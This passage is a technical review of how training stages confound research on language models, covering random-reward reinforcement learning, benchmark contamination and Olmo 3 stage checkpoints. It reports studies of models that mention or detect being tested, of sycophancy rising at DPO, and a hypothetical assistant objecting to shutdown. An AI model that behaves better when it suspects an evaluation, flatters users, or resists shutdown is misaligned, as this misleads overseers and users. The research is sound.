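Some developers deliberately include instruction data in pretraining. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) cites technical reports that explicitly describe this for Qwen, OLMo 1.7 and MAP-Neo. The developer of StableLM 2 reworked some of the model's pretraining datasets to look more like question answering. Google and Meta chose the pretraining mixtures for Gemma and Llama 3 by testing candidates on benchmarks, which is less direct but still favours text that prepares a model for the benchmarks' tasks. Reports of these practices begin in late 2023.

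Assistant-like text can also enter the training data without any decision by the developer. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, people have posted its answers across the web, and later crawls collect them. This may be why the base models in Maczan's study sometimes described themselves as language models even in plain text, although instruction data would have the same effect. When a developer does not publish its corpus, outsiders cannot tell how much chatbot output or instruction data it contains.

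### How much mid-training can change

The Allen Institute for AI, which develops the OLMo models, releases checkpoints from before and after mid-training, so outside researchers can measure the effect of a step that they cannot isolate in most model families. Chang, Lo and colleagues (2026) measured it in *How2Everything* using How2Bench, a set of 7,000 tasks drawn from web pages on 14 topics. Each task gives a goal, a list of resources and a number of steps, and the model has to write the procedure. A judge model then checks for any error that would stop a reader from reaching the goal. In a task about selling a share of a jointly owned flat, for example, one answer left out the 30 days that the seller must give the co-owners to respond. The score is the percentage of procedures with no such error. The judge agreed with the majority of three human annotators on 80.5 per cent of 200 examples.

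| Model | End of pretraining | Released base model | Chat model | Mid-training step | Post-training step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B | 1.59 | 6.39 | 5.96 | +4.80 | −0.43 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 10.43 | 22.29 | 27.36 | +11.86 | +5.07 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 17.74 | 35.50 | 40.56 | +17.76 | +5.06 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 21.59 | 24.91 | 30.23 | +3.32 | +5.32 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 31.00 | 38.31 | 43.16 | +7.31 | +4.85 |

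A researcher with only the base and chat versions of OLMo 2 7B would see a gain of 5 points and miss the 12 points gained earlier, in mid-training. With the 1B model, the same researcher would conclude that training a model to be an assistant does not improve its how-to advice, even though the score quadrupled during mid-training. In Olmo 3 7B, however, post-training added more than mid-training did.

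The step sizes are less certain than the decimals suggest. In a second set of scores, which Chang and colleagues list next to some measures of formatting, OLMo 2 7B goes from 6.57 to 17.91 after mid-training and 27.62 after post-training, so the mid-training step is only slightly larger. The 1B model improves in post-training, from 3.47 to 4.34. The judge also tends to favour longer answers, and the 1B chat version wrote shorter ones than the base version. The small fall in the table is therefore no evidence that post-training harmed the 1B model.

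Instruction-like text may not account for all of the improvement during mid-training. Developers usually lower the learning rate at this stage, which tends to improve a network whatever the data, and better reference material would also help with how-to questions. If the other changes did no harm, the total improvement is an upper bound on the effect of the instruction-like text in mid-training.

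### The dispute over random rewards

The best-known case of a base model misleading researchers concerns RLVR, in which a program checks each answer. The usual algorithm, GRPO, has the network write a group of answers to each problem and gives each answer an advantage,

A = (r − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards),

where r is the answer's reward. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and the others less so. If a coin toss decides each reward, the expected advantage is zero for every answer, right or wrong, and the network should learn nothing about mathematics.

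In *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025), training with random rewards raised the score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model specialised in mathematics, by 21.4 points on the MATH-500 benchmark. Correct rewards raised it by 29.1 points. Other model families did not respond this way. Llama and OLMo 2 gained little or got worse, according to *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of errors in such rewards.

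Many researchers had been testing new training methods on Qwen2.5 base models, and several reported large gains with little or no supervision. If assigning rewards at random produces most of the gain, a method that produces a similar gain may have contributed nothing of its own. The cause must then be something about the base model, and Alibaba has not published the data that would show what it is.

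Part of the gain may come from how researchers measured the starting point. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, found that Qwen's base models score much lower on MATH-500 with the official chat template than without it. When they compared the training curves with the higher score, most of the apparent gain from reinforcement learning turned out to be recovery of the performance lost to the template. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu, in an online critique of several papers of this kind, similarly argue that a method said to improve reasoning should at least beat what the original model achieves with a few worked examples in the prompt. Neither objection explains why uninformative rewards would help a model recover.

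Shao and colleagues' own explanation, in the conference version of *Spurious Rewards*, concerns a detail of GRPO known as clipping. The algorithm limits how far one update can move a token's probability:

p_new / p_old ≤ 1 + ε.

With ε = 0.2, a token with a probability of 0.5 can rise to 0.6, while a token with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012. Frequent behaviours therefore have more room to grow, even when the rewards are random. Qwen2.5-Math, for example, often writes code as part of its solutions. Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*, a blog post about the paper, reports that under spurious rewards the share of answers using code rose from about 65 to over 90 per cent, and accuracy rose too. On this account, training made the model use its best method more often without teaching it any mathematics.

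Wu and colleagues argue instead that Qwen had already been trained on the test problems. They gave each model the first 60 per cent of every MATH-500 problem and let it continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word in 54.60 per cent of cases, and Llama 3.1 8B in 3.80 per cent. Qwen also gave the correct answer to 53.6 per cent of these unfinished problems. It completed none of the problems in LiveMathBench, a newer benchmark. The 2024 and 2025 problems from the AIME, an annual American mathematics competition, are similar in kind, but Qwen completed 6 of the 30 from 2024 and none from 2025.

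This is strong evidence that MATH-500 problems were in Qwen's training data. To show that the leak also explains the effect of random rewards, Wu and colleagues generated new arithmetic problems and trained the model on them. Correct rewards produced steady gains, but random rewards made training unstable and gave no reliable improvement. They conclude that this rules out Qwen's general mathematical ability as the explanation. That goes a little too far, because the new problems are also a different kind of task from those in MATH-500. Solving them means evaluating long expressions with awkward fractions, and a habit that helps with competition problems may be of little use there.

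Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, looked for the memorised answers inside the network. Copying activations from the trained Qwen model into the original one recovered much of the improvement, but the same procedure recovered very little in Llama. As training on incorrect rewards continued, Qwen assigned higher probability to the correct MATH-500 answers but lower probability to the text as a whole. In Llama and OLMo 2, both probabilities fell.

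The weak point is how Yan and colleagues chose the questions. They treated a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards, but a model that merely switched to writing code would start getting some questions right too. Their results on LiveMathBench also suggest that memory is not the only cause. Accuracy rose slightly, and the model improved on the same questions whether the rewards were correct, incorrect or random. They attribute this to better formatting and to abilities the model already had.

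In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) reject clipping as the cause of the gains from random rewards and doubt that leaked answers fully explain them. They derive a bound on clipping's effect and argue that the effect is too weak to teach the model anything, although clipping does make the model's output less varied. They also report gains from random rewards in Llama models and in QwQ, a reasoning model from Alibaba. Their explanation is that random rewards do less damage to a strong model. If a coin toss decides which answers are rewarded, about 10% of the rewarded answers will be wrong for a model that is right 90% of the time, compared with about 90% for a model that is right 10% of the time. The experiments included distilled models, which had already learned from another model's output, so not all of the gains are evidence about base models.

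The choice of training prompts may also matter. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B and OLMo 3 with random rewards, using either 100 mathematics prompts or 10,000 prompts on many subjects. They conclude that random rewards can help on a narrow set of prompts if the model already tends to answer correctly, but that on a broad set random rewards make the output more random and the model less capable. The narrow set was also a hundred times smaller, so the comparison does not separate the effect of the prompts' variety from the effect of their number.

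All these accounts point to something in the starting model, but most of the experiments compare Qwen with Llama or OLMo, which differ from it in nearly everything. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, removed most of those differences by comparing two checkpoints of OLMo 2 7B, one from the end of pretraining and one from 5 billion tokens into mid-training. Each checkpoint wrote answers to newly generated arithmetic word problems, and the answers received random rewards. Mao and colleagues then trained both checkpoints on the same stored sets of answers and rewards, running each combination of checkpoint and set 16 times.

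| Answers written by | Checkpoint trained | Accuracy before | Mean gain | Best final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining checkpoint | Pretraining | 2.5% | +0.6 | 9.5% |
| Pretraining checkpoint | Mid-training | 13.5% | +4.5 | 80.0% |
| Mid-training checkpoint | Pretraining | 2.5% | +2.9 | 14.0% |
| Mid-training checkpoint | Mid-training | 13.5% | +13.7 | 57.0% |

The mid-training checkpoint gained more from both sets. Chen and colleagues' explanation cannot account for this, because it depends on how many wrong answers happen to earn a reward, and that number was the same for both models. Leaked answers are also an unlikely cause, since the problems were new. A short period of mid-training had changed how the model responded to the same training.

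The means are a better guide than the best runs. When the mid-training checkpoint learned from the other checkpoint's answers, its 16 runs gained 72 points in total, but 66.5 of those came from the run that reached 80 per cent. The other 15 gained about 0.4 points on average. When it learned from its own answers, the result depended less on a single run. Without the best run, the remaining runs still gained almost 12 points on average.

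In a further experiment, Mao and colleagues had each checkpoint generate new answers during training. At the end of pretraining, random rewards added 4.3 points on average and correct rewards added 79.5. At the first mid-training checkpoint, random rewards added 26.8 points, mostly because of four of the eight runs. This was the largest gain among the twelve mid-training checkpoints. Only three gained more than 10 points, and the worst result was a loss of 11.8. Mid-training made large gains from random rewards possible in OLMo 2 but far from reliable, which may be why earlier studies of the finished model did not find them.

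Mao and colleagues also replaced the questions with random tokens and kept only the instruction to solve a mathematics problem, show the reasoning and give the answer in a set format. In its best run, a later mid-training checkpoint still improved from 20.5 to 68.5 per cent accuracy. Without the instruction, accuracy never rose above 23 per cent. With no question in the prompt, the model had no particular answer to retrieve, so training must have strengthened some general way of responding to mathematics problems. Mao and colleagues leave open whether that was a real skill or just a more reliable way of setting out answers.

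Gupta and Joshi still treat the dispute as unresolved, and the explanations don't exclude one another. Leaked problems probably account for a good part of Qwen's gain on MATH-500, since the evidence that it was trained on them is so direct, but they cannot explain OLMo 2's gains on new problems. In both explanations, the cause is training done before the base model was released, so a researcher who starts from Qwen2.5-Math-7B and controls every later step still hasn't controlled for that cause.

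Mao and colleagues left chat models out of their study because earlier post-training would have made the results harder to interpret. Their results suggest the same caution should apply to mid-training.

### Giving every model the same preparation

Nobody outside the company can remove instruction-like data from a finished base model, so Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues propose fine-tuning every model on the same large set of task examples before comparing them. They call the underlying problem "training on the test task". A developer can gain an advantage without leaking any test questions, because training on other multiple-choice questions will raise a model's score on a multiple-choice test.

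They tried this on 56 base models with between 70 million and 70 billion parameters, using MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and the school mathematics problems of GSM8K. They modelled accuracy as

accuracy = α · max(0, log C − cₑ) + θN + r + error.

Here C is the computing power used in pretraining, cₑ is the point at which scores begin to rise above chance, r is the score from guessing, and N is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones. The coefficient θ is the advantage of the newer models at equal computing power, which was about 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

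The researchers then fine-tuned all 56 models on about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other tests, and separately on about 600,000 math problems. The older models improved a lot and the newer ones much less. In both cases θ shrank to half a point and was no longer statistically significant. Qwen 1.5 had looked clearly better than Llama 2 and Pythia before fine-tuning, but afterwards all three families followed much the same trend.

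A test with only the older models supports this reading. Copies fine-tuned on the task data outscored the originals by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K, close to the gap between the newer and older models. When the researchers then gave the copies and the originals the same further fine-tuning, the difference between them fell to 0.6 points on each test.

The newer models' advantage depended more on the format of the questions than on their content. On two other tests, ARC and HellaSwag, the newer models had no significant advantage when the researchers compared the probabilities a model gave to the text of each possible answer. When the researchers rewrote the same questions as multiple choice, with lettered options, the newer models led by 11 to 12 points. Memorising the questions would probably have helped in both formats, so the newer models seem to have been better at multiple-choice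 tests without knowing more.

In the notation from the start of this section, the adjustment replaces each model's mᵢ with a common value, so the remaining differences reflect gᵢ. This works only if task practice has diminishing returns and the fine-tuning continues until more would not help. Otherwise, a model that started with more practice keeps part of its advantage. The fine-tuning data must also suit the test. On MMLU-Pro, which has ten options per question instead of four, the newer models' advantage fell only from 3.6 to 2.4 points with the adjustment. When the researchers cut the questions to four options, it fell from 4.9 to 1.6 points and was no longer significant.

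The adjustment does not correct for leaked questions, since a model that has memorised MATH-500 can still reproduce the answers after fine-tuning. The estimates also do not rule out other differences between old and new models. On GSM8K, the newer models' estimated advantage after accounting for task practice was 0.0 points, with a standard error of 3.2, so the data are compatible with a real difference of several points in either direction.

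Giving every model the same fine-tuning helps to compare how well they can do a task after practice, but it cannot recover what they would have done without their earlier training. This is a problem for studies of where a behaviour comes from. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether base models refuse harmful requests because of chatbot text in their pretraining data. Fine-tuning them all on refusals would make them all refuse, which would erase the difference the researcher wanted to explain.

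### Finding a cleaner starting point

Researchers can try to avoid the problem by using an older base model. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, trained the Pythia models on the Pile, a public text collection from 2020. The Pile predates ChatGPT, and Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues point out that it is unlikely to contain much test-like data. But old models are weak. Without fine-tuning, every Pythia model scored at chance level on MMLU. If Pythia does not show a behaviour, that may be because ordinary text does not teach it or because the model is not capable enough. Comparing Pythia with a newer model that does show the behaviour cannot settle which, because the two differ in both training data and capability. Old training data can also include instructions, answers to questions and refusals, since people wrote all of these on the web long before there were chatbots.

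A checkpoint from before mid-training allows a closer comparison, because the size, architecture and pretraining data stay the same. The OLMo 2 and Olmo 3 releases include such checkpoints, but most open-weight families do not. These checkpoints are harder to test than finished base models, because a low score is poor evidence of inability. The OLMo 2 checkpoint that Mao and colleagues took from the end of pretraining solved 2.5 per cent of the arithmetic problems, yet it averaged 82 per cent after 500 steps of training with correct rewards. Such checkpoints have also been trained on any instructions and chatbot answers in the pretraining data.

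With a fully open model, researchers can search the training data for such text, including benchmark questions, stock phrases such as "As an AI language model", and whole conversations between a user and an assistant. A search for exact words misses paraphrases and translations, so finding no match doesn't prove that the data contains no such text. Researchers can also search by meaning. To build How2Bench, Chang and colleagues spent $5,717 using a language model to extract how-to procedures from 980,000 pages of a public web corpus. This yielded 351,162 usable procedures, so a model can learn a good deal about giving instructions from ordinary web pages.

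A search cannot show whether the text it finds affected the model. To test for such an effect, Chang and colleagues put a fixed set of how-to pages into the mid-training data of Olmo 3 7B between zero and ten times, and then asked the model for the procedures on those pages. Ten exposures cut the model's perplexity on the pages, a measure of how poorly it predicts the text, from 10.4 to 1.4, which means it had nearly memorised them. Its score on the procedures rose only from 14.0 to 16.5, and was slightly higher, at 17.3, after a single exposure.

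## Following a behaviour through published training stages

Comparing a base model with its chat version treats everything between them as one step. Some developers also release stage checkpoints, copies of the model saved after each stage of post-training. By testing all of them, a researcher can date a change to one stage. For a model that went through SFT, DPO and RLVR, the total difference splits into three:

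Y(RLVR) − Y(base) = [Y(SFT) − Y(base)] + [Y(DPO) − Y(SFT)] + [Y(RLVR) − Y(DPO)].

Successive training stages can move a score in opposite directions, so a small total change may hide larger ones. Olmo 3.1 Think 32B and its SFT checkpoint both score 69.1 on AlpacaEval 2, in which a judge model compares chat answers with those of a reference model. DPO raised the score to 78.6, and reinforcement learning then lowered it again. Anyone who tested only the SFT checkpoint and the final model would conclude that the later stages had no effect on chat quality.

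The checkpoints from SFT onwards normally share a chat template, so the second and third brackets compare models under the same prompts. The first bracket includes the base model, which is hard to test fairly, so a change dated to SFT is less certain than one dated to a later stage.

### The Olmo 3 checkpoints

Many recent stage-by-stage studies use Olmo 3, a fully open model family that the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) released on 20 November 2025. Ai2 introduced Olmo 3.1 on 12 December in an update to its announcement, *Olmo 3*. In the technical report, also called *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) describe base models with 7 and 32 billion parameters and three lines of post-training.

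The Think line writes out its reasoning before it answers. For the 7B model, SFT used about 2.27 million examples, and two other reasoning models, Alibaba's QwQ-32B and DeepSeek's R1, wrote many of the responses. The DPO data paired preferred answers from Qwen3 32B with rejected answers from the much weaker Qwen3 0.6B. The last stage was reinforcement learning on roughly 100,000 prompts in mathematics, coding, instruction following and general chat, where a judge model supplied some of the rewards. The Instruct line answers without written reasoning. RL-Zero, available only at 7B, applies reinforcement learning to the base model with no SFT or DPO.

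Instruct SFT began from the Think SFT checkpoint, according to *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026), so a comparison of the base model with the Instruct SFT checkpoint spans two rounds of SFT. *Represented but misread* describes Think and Instruct as two lines that start from the same base model, which is true only indirectly. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) measured how much a model's explanations help to predict its behaviour. The score rose over post-training as a whole, but it fell between the Think SFT and Instruct SFT checkpoints. A researcher who left out the Think SFT checkpoint would have missed the fall.

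Other developers have since released training stages too. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes one public repository for each post-training stage, along with the data and code. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) promises checkpoints from every major stage of a model built on AMD hardware. *Coopshift* (2026), a study of cooperation between models, assembled base, SFT and final checkpoints from seven families, including SmolLM2, Zephyr and InternLM2. The last stage was DPO in some families and reinforcement learning in others, so the effect of the final stage is not directly comparable across families. Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro* (30 November 2026) describes its newest suite as five small base models, so the suite has no post-training stages to compare.

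### When Olmo 3 begins to mention being tested

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. If models behave better when they suspect a test, safety evaluations will make them look safer than they are. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, looked for evaluation awareness in the base, SFT, DPO and final Think checkpoints of both sizes of Olmo 3.

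Heidari and colleagues gave each checkpoint 1,000 prompts from MASK, an honesty benchmark that pressures models to say something false, and sampled three answers to each. GPT-5.4 then scored every answer from 0 (no sign of evaluation awareness) to 3 (the model changed its answer because it believed it was being evaluated). They instructed GPT-5.4 to choose the lower score when in doubt. They also had it score the same answers from 0 to 100, this time defining only the two ends of the scale and omitting the instruction about doubtful cases.

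| Share of answers scored above zero | Base | SFT | DPO | Think |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, scale of 0–3 | 0.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 3.2% |
| 7B, scale of 0–100 | 9.2% | 66.8% | 58.4% | 57.6% |
| 32B, scale of 0–3 | 0.9% | 3.4% | 3.8% | 6.1% |
| 32B, scale of 0–100 | 14.9% | 63.9% | 56.7% | 59.8% |

On the longer scale, the behaviour clearly seems to start at SFT. Most of the base models' answers score zero, most of the SFT checkpoints' answers score above zero, with a large cluster near 98, and the later stages make little difference. The shorter scale shows only a tiny rise at SFT. For the 32B model, that rise is 2.5 points, and the final stage adds almost as much, 2.3 points. A researcher with only the longer scale would say that reinforcement learning had no part in the behaviour.

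The two scales hardly agree on which answers show awareness. Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

For the 7B SFT checkpoint, the two scores agreed on whether an answer was above zero in 36.6 per cent of cases. Given how often each score was above zero, chance would produce about 34.4 per cent agreement, so κ was 0.03. κ was no higher than 0.09 for any checkpoint.

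Heidari and colleagues read 80 Olmo and Qwen answers that scored 0 on the shorter scale and at least 75 on the longer one. Only four mentioned an evaluation. The others mostly contained reasoning about the task, such as a reminder to stick to an assigned role. The cluster near 98 is therefore poor evidence of evaluation awareness. It may reflect written reasoning, which the Think line learns in SFT. The base model answered directly, without such reasoning.

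That explanation is incomplete, because Qwen3 also reasons before answering and only 3 per cent of its answers scored above zero on the longer scale. The judge may have received Olmo's reasoning but usually only Qwen's final answer. The judge's prompt calls the text a final answer, yet the high-scoring examples in the paper are passages of reasoning.

Heidari and colleagues also computed a direction in the model's internal activity from 16 pairs of prompts that differed only in whether they suggested real use or a test. This direction partly separated benchmark questions from ordinary user requests even in the base models, and it separated them better after SFT. The base models may therefore represent the difference between tests and real use even though they rarely mention tests. But benchmark questions also differ from user requests in topic, style and length, which may explain part of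 the separation.

A second study of the same family, *Tracing Eval-Awareness Emergence Through Training of OLMo 3*, found a different pattern. Bharadwaj and Kirk (2026) sampled eight answers to each of 444 harmful or adversarial requests and used a judge model to check whether the written reasoning considered the possibility of a test. They also tested checkpoints saved within stages. At the end of pretraining, about 1.2 per cent of the reasoning considered this possibility. The rate was high throughout SFT, fell sharply at DPO and rose again during reinforcement learning, by about half on average across five benchmarks.

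Both studies found a rise at SFT. At DPO, Heidari and colleagues found a slight increase in the 32B model on the shorter scale, whereas Bharadwaj and Kirk found a steep fall. The studies used different prompts and judges, and may have measured different behaviours. A commenter on the online version of *Tracing Eval-Awareness Emergence Through Training of OLMo 3* pointed out that in some of the flagged passages the model only suspects the user of probing its limits. That suspicion is reasonable when someone is attempting a jailbreak, and much less worrying than a model behaving well because it thinks it is being audited.

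Because Ai2 publishes its data, Bharadwaj and Kirk could search it for the cause of the rise at SFT. They took 6,735 safety prompts that appear in both the SFT and the DPO data and applied the same judge to the responses. DeepSeek-R1 had written the SFT responses, and 21 per cent of them mentioned a possible test, compared with 8 per cent of the preferred DPO responses and 1.6 per cent of the rejected ones. SFT trains the model to imitate its examples, so these mentions are a convincing explanation of the rise.

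It does not explain the fall at DPO. Bharadwaj and Kirk suggest that the model learned from the many preferred responses that mention no test. But the DPO loss depends on the gap between the preferred and rejected responses, and here the preferred ones mention tests more often, which should push the rate up. The commenters raised this objection too, and one suggested that DPO may have strengthened some other feature of the answers that coincides with fewer mentions of tests. Nobody outside Ai2 can make the same search for reinforcement learning, because Ai2 has not released the answers the model wrote during training.

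### Judging sources by their methods and their numbers

*Trust, but Don't Verify* (Pradhan and Goley, 2026) uses published training stages to find when a weakness appears. The study tests how models weigh conflicting sources. A model reads a workplace chat in which four sources estimate the same quantity, such as the share of customers a company retains, and then gives its own estimate. One source, the analyst, disagrees with the rest. Pradhan and Goley vary only how the analyst's claim is presented: on its own, with a sound method, with technical jargon that does not suit the problem, or with a sound method and impossible statistics, such as a 95 per cent confidence interval of 74.97 to 75.03 per cent from 2,400 accounts.

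They measure the analyst's influence as

SPI = (ŷ − c) / (a − c),

where ŷ is the model's estimate, a the analyst's figure and c the average of the other sources that give one. If the others average 80 per cent, the analyst says 50 and the model answers 65, the index is 0.5. Discrimination of methods is the index for a sound method minus the index for an unsuitable one. Discrimination of statistics is the index for valid numbers minus the index for impossible ones. A careful reader would score well above zero on both.

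| Olmo 3 Think | SFT | DPO | RLVR (3.0) | RLVR (3.1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of a sound method over a bare claim | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| Discrimination of methods | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.53 | 0.61 |
| Discrimination of statistics | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.06 |

Discrimination of methods falls from 0.44 to 0.39 at DPO, although Pradhan and Goley write that it "improves monotonically" from SFT to the last round of reinforcement learning. The 95 per cent intervals, 0.42 to 0.47 and 0.37 to 0.42, barely overlap, so the fall is probably more than sampling noise.

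The first row helps to explain the dip, since even a sound method moved the model less after DPO. Subtracting the second row from the first gives the influence an unsuitable method has beyond that of a bare claim, which falls at every stage (0.17, 0.11, 0.08 and 0.06). DPO seems to have made the model less responsive to both sound and unsuitable methods, while reinforcement learning restored the influence of only the sound ones.

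Discrimination of statistics stays close to zero throughout, though the last two values are reliably positive. Yet when Pradhan and Goley showed the final model the claim about customer retention on its own and asked for a statistical review, it identified the impossible interval 97 per cent of the time. Something keeps the model from using that ability when it has several sources to weigh.

Pradhan and Goley conclude that the weakness "is not an artifact of preference or reasoning alignment", since it was there before DPO and reinforcement learning. The results show that Olmo 3's own DPO and reinforcement learning did not create it, but not that pretraining did, because the earliest checkpoint in the series had already been through SFT. The paper calls this checkpoint the "SFT base", which makes the earlier training easy to overlook. The weakness could come from ordinary text, in which published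 statistics are nearly always consistent, from mid-training, or from the SFT examples. Those examples include reasoning by QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, so Olmo 3 may also have picked up the weakness from models that had already been through reinforcement learning. Testing the base model too would narrow this down, although a base model that ignored the impossible statistics might not be attempting the task.

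### What a stage's date leaves open

Knowing the stage at which a behaviour appears narrows the search for its cause but doesn't identify it, because each stage changes the data, the loss and the learning rate together. Developers also choose which checkpoints to keep. For the Think line's SFT stage, Ettinger and colleagues trained several versions at different learning rates, compared them on benchmarks and informal questions, and released a weighted average of two, so the SFT checkpoint did not come from a single training run.

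*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) shows that the rate at which Olmo 3 7B wrongly agrees with users more than doubled at DPO and stayed high after RLVR. The DPO data came from several sources, including 125,000 pairs that contrast a strong model with a weak one and 125,000 pairs chosen with the help of a GPT judge. When the researchers trained on each source separately, the strong-and-weak pairs produced more sycophancy than the judged pairs, a difference that the stage checkpoints alone could not have shown.

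Sometimes a behaviour changes during a stage that contains no obvious cause. The SFT data for Olmo 3 Think 32B include about 86,000 safety prompts, and the safety score after SFT was 64.8. The reinforcement learning data have no safety category. Yet when Ai2 extended reinforcement learning from 750 to 2,300 steps to make Olmo 3.1, the safety score rose from 68.8 to 83.6, by far the largest gain in the series. The comparison is unusually clean because the two models differ only in how long this last stage ran.

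Evaluation awareness grew over the same period, but it can explain little of the gain. Bharadwaj and Kirk cite an earlier study by Goodfire and the UK AISI in which 3 to 6 per cent of answers mentioned a test, and in those answers the model refused harmful requests 3 to 18 percentage points more often. Even at the top of both ranges, that adds only about one point to the overall refusal rate (0.06 × 18). Unspoken awareness could add more, and so could the judge model that graded the general chat answers, if it scored cautious answers higher.

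The stages also come in only one order, so the measured effect of reinforcement learning is its effect after SFT and DPO, Y(SFT, DPO, RL) − Y(SFT, DPO). This may differ from its effect directly after SFT, Y(SFT, RL) − Y(SFT). Ettinger and colleagues tried both and found that reinforcement learning improved the model more after DPO. Apertus 1.5 puts reinforcement learning before DPO, but its base model and data are also different, so comparing it with these models does not isolate the effect of order. RL-Zero can be used to check whether reinforcement learning can produce a behaviour without prior SFT, but it does not isolate the effect of order either, because its training prompts differ from those of the Think line.

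Developers normally release one run of each stage, and another run of the same recipe might behave differently. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) repeated the SFT and DPO stages of OLMo 2 1B with different random seeds and found that the resulting models were vulnerable to different attacks. The confidence intervals in Pradhan and Goley's study, which come from about 7,680 trials per stage, show how precisely they measured these particular checkpoints. They don't measure how much the 0.05 fall at DPO would vary if Ai2 trained the model again. A fall that small could be an accident of one run, but the rise in discrimination from 0.39 to 0.61 over the two rounds of reinforcement learning would be harder to dismiss.

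Researchers can partly make up for the shortage of checkpoints by making their own. A group studying evaluation awareness repeated the first 100 steps of SFT for the 32B Think model with Ai2's code and data, and published checkpoints saved every 25 steps as cbai-eval-awareness' *OLMo-3-32B SFT*. These could show whether the model starts to mention tests almost immediately or only after many examples.

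This method works only if the open model shows the behaviour. *Not X, but When* (2026) studied an overused construction in Mandarin text written by AI. The models available through companies' interfaces used it between 2.38 and 8.68 times per 10,000 characters, compared with 0.94 in human writing. Twelve open checkpoints from five families, including OLMo 2 and Tülu 3, used it between 0 and 1.41 times, and ten of them used it less than 0.5 times. The open models' SFT and DPO stages are therefore unlikely to reveal at which stage the companies' models began to overuse it. Bharadwaj and Kirk have the same doubt about evaluation awareness, because Olmo 3's training differs considerably from that of the leading closed models.

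Olmo 3 also depends on undocumented post-training, though less visibly. The SFT responses that taught it to mention tests are public, but DeepSeek-R1 wrote them, and DeepSeek has not published the data that would show why R1 writes such things. Researchers can use Olmo 3's published stages to trace this behaviour back to R1, but R1's undocumented post-training remains a confound.

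## Redoing post-training with an open recipe

Few developers publish the stages of their post-training as Ai2 does for Olmo 3. For other models, a researcher can train the base model with an open recipe, in which every prompt, response and setting is public. This produces a second assistant from the same base model as the developer's chat version.

In the earlier notation, let j = K stand for the known recipe. Leaving the error aside,

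Y(1, K) − Y(1, 0) = p_K + c_1K

and

Y(1, 1) − Y(1, K) = (p₁ − p_K) + (c₁₁ − c_1K).

The upper line is the effect of training that anyone can inspect. The lower line compares the developer's assistant with the new one, and the base model's contribution b₁ cancels. If only one of the two assistants shows a behaviour, the difference in post-training must be the cause.

The comparison does not show which procedure caused a difference between the two assistants. Suppose the developer's assistant never objects to being shut down and the new one sometimes does. The developer may have trained the objection away, or the open recipe may have introduced it. To find out, the researcher can test the base model and search the open data for such objections. If both assistants show a behaviour, it may come from the base model, or both procedures may teach it. The second explanation is less likely if a thorough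 search of the open data finds no examples of the behaviour.

### How Tülu 3 turns Llama 3.1 into an assistant

Ai2 published the Tülu 3 recipe in November 2024, and several later open models have borrowed from it. In *Tülu 3*, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) applied it to Meta's Llama 3.1 base models with 8 and 70 billion parameters and, with small changes, to the 405-billion-parameter model.

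The team first collected about 23.3 million prompts, mostly from public sources. Nearly 22 million came from a single mathematics dataset. To fill gaps, the team had OpenAI's GPT-4o write new problems, giving it one of about 250,000 short descriptions of a person each time so that the problems would vary.

The team then checked the training data for leaked benchmark questions. A question counted as leaked if more than half of its tokens lay in eight-token sequences that also occurred in a single training prompt. If a dataset contained more than 2 per cent of a benchmark's questions, the team dropped the dataset or removed the matching prompts.

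The SFT stage used 939,344 prompts:

| Purpose | Examples | Share | Main sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 334,252 | 36% | Problems by GPT-4o, NuminaMath, OpenMathInstruct 2 |
| Coding | 142,275 | 15% | Evol CodeAlpaca, Python problems by GPT-4o |
| General chat | 116,872 | 12% | WildChat, No Robots, OpenAssistant |
| Safety and non-compliance | 110,983 | 12% | WildJailbreak, WildGuardMix, CoCoNot |
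| Knowledge | 104,982 | 11% | FLAN v2, SciRIFF, TableGPT |
| Many languages | 100,000 | 11% | Aya |
| Precise instructions | 29,980 | 3% | Instructions by GPT-4o |

The team usually kept existing responses written by people or leading models. It used GPT-4o to write most of the missing responses and to replace those from weaker models. It then trained on the data for two passes, with a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶ for the 8B model and 2 × 10⁻⁶ for the 70B model.

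To build the preference data, the team usually had four models, drawn at random from a pool, answer each prompt. Sometimes one of the answers came from Tülu 3's SFT checkpoint. GPT-4o rated every answer from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, instruction-following, honesty and truthfulness. The team used the answer with the highest mean rating as the preferred one and picked the rejected one at random from those with lower means. The final sets had 271,409 pairs for the 8B model and 334,302 for the 70B model.

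Lambert and colleagues trained on these pairs with a version of DPO that divides each response's r(y) by its length in tokens. It minimises

−log σ( β [ r(preferred) / length(preferred) − r(rejected) / length(rejected) ] ).

People and grading models tend to favour long answers, and the division weakens that bias. The team set β to 5 and made one pass through the pairs.

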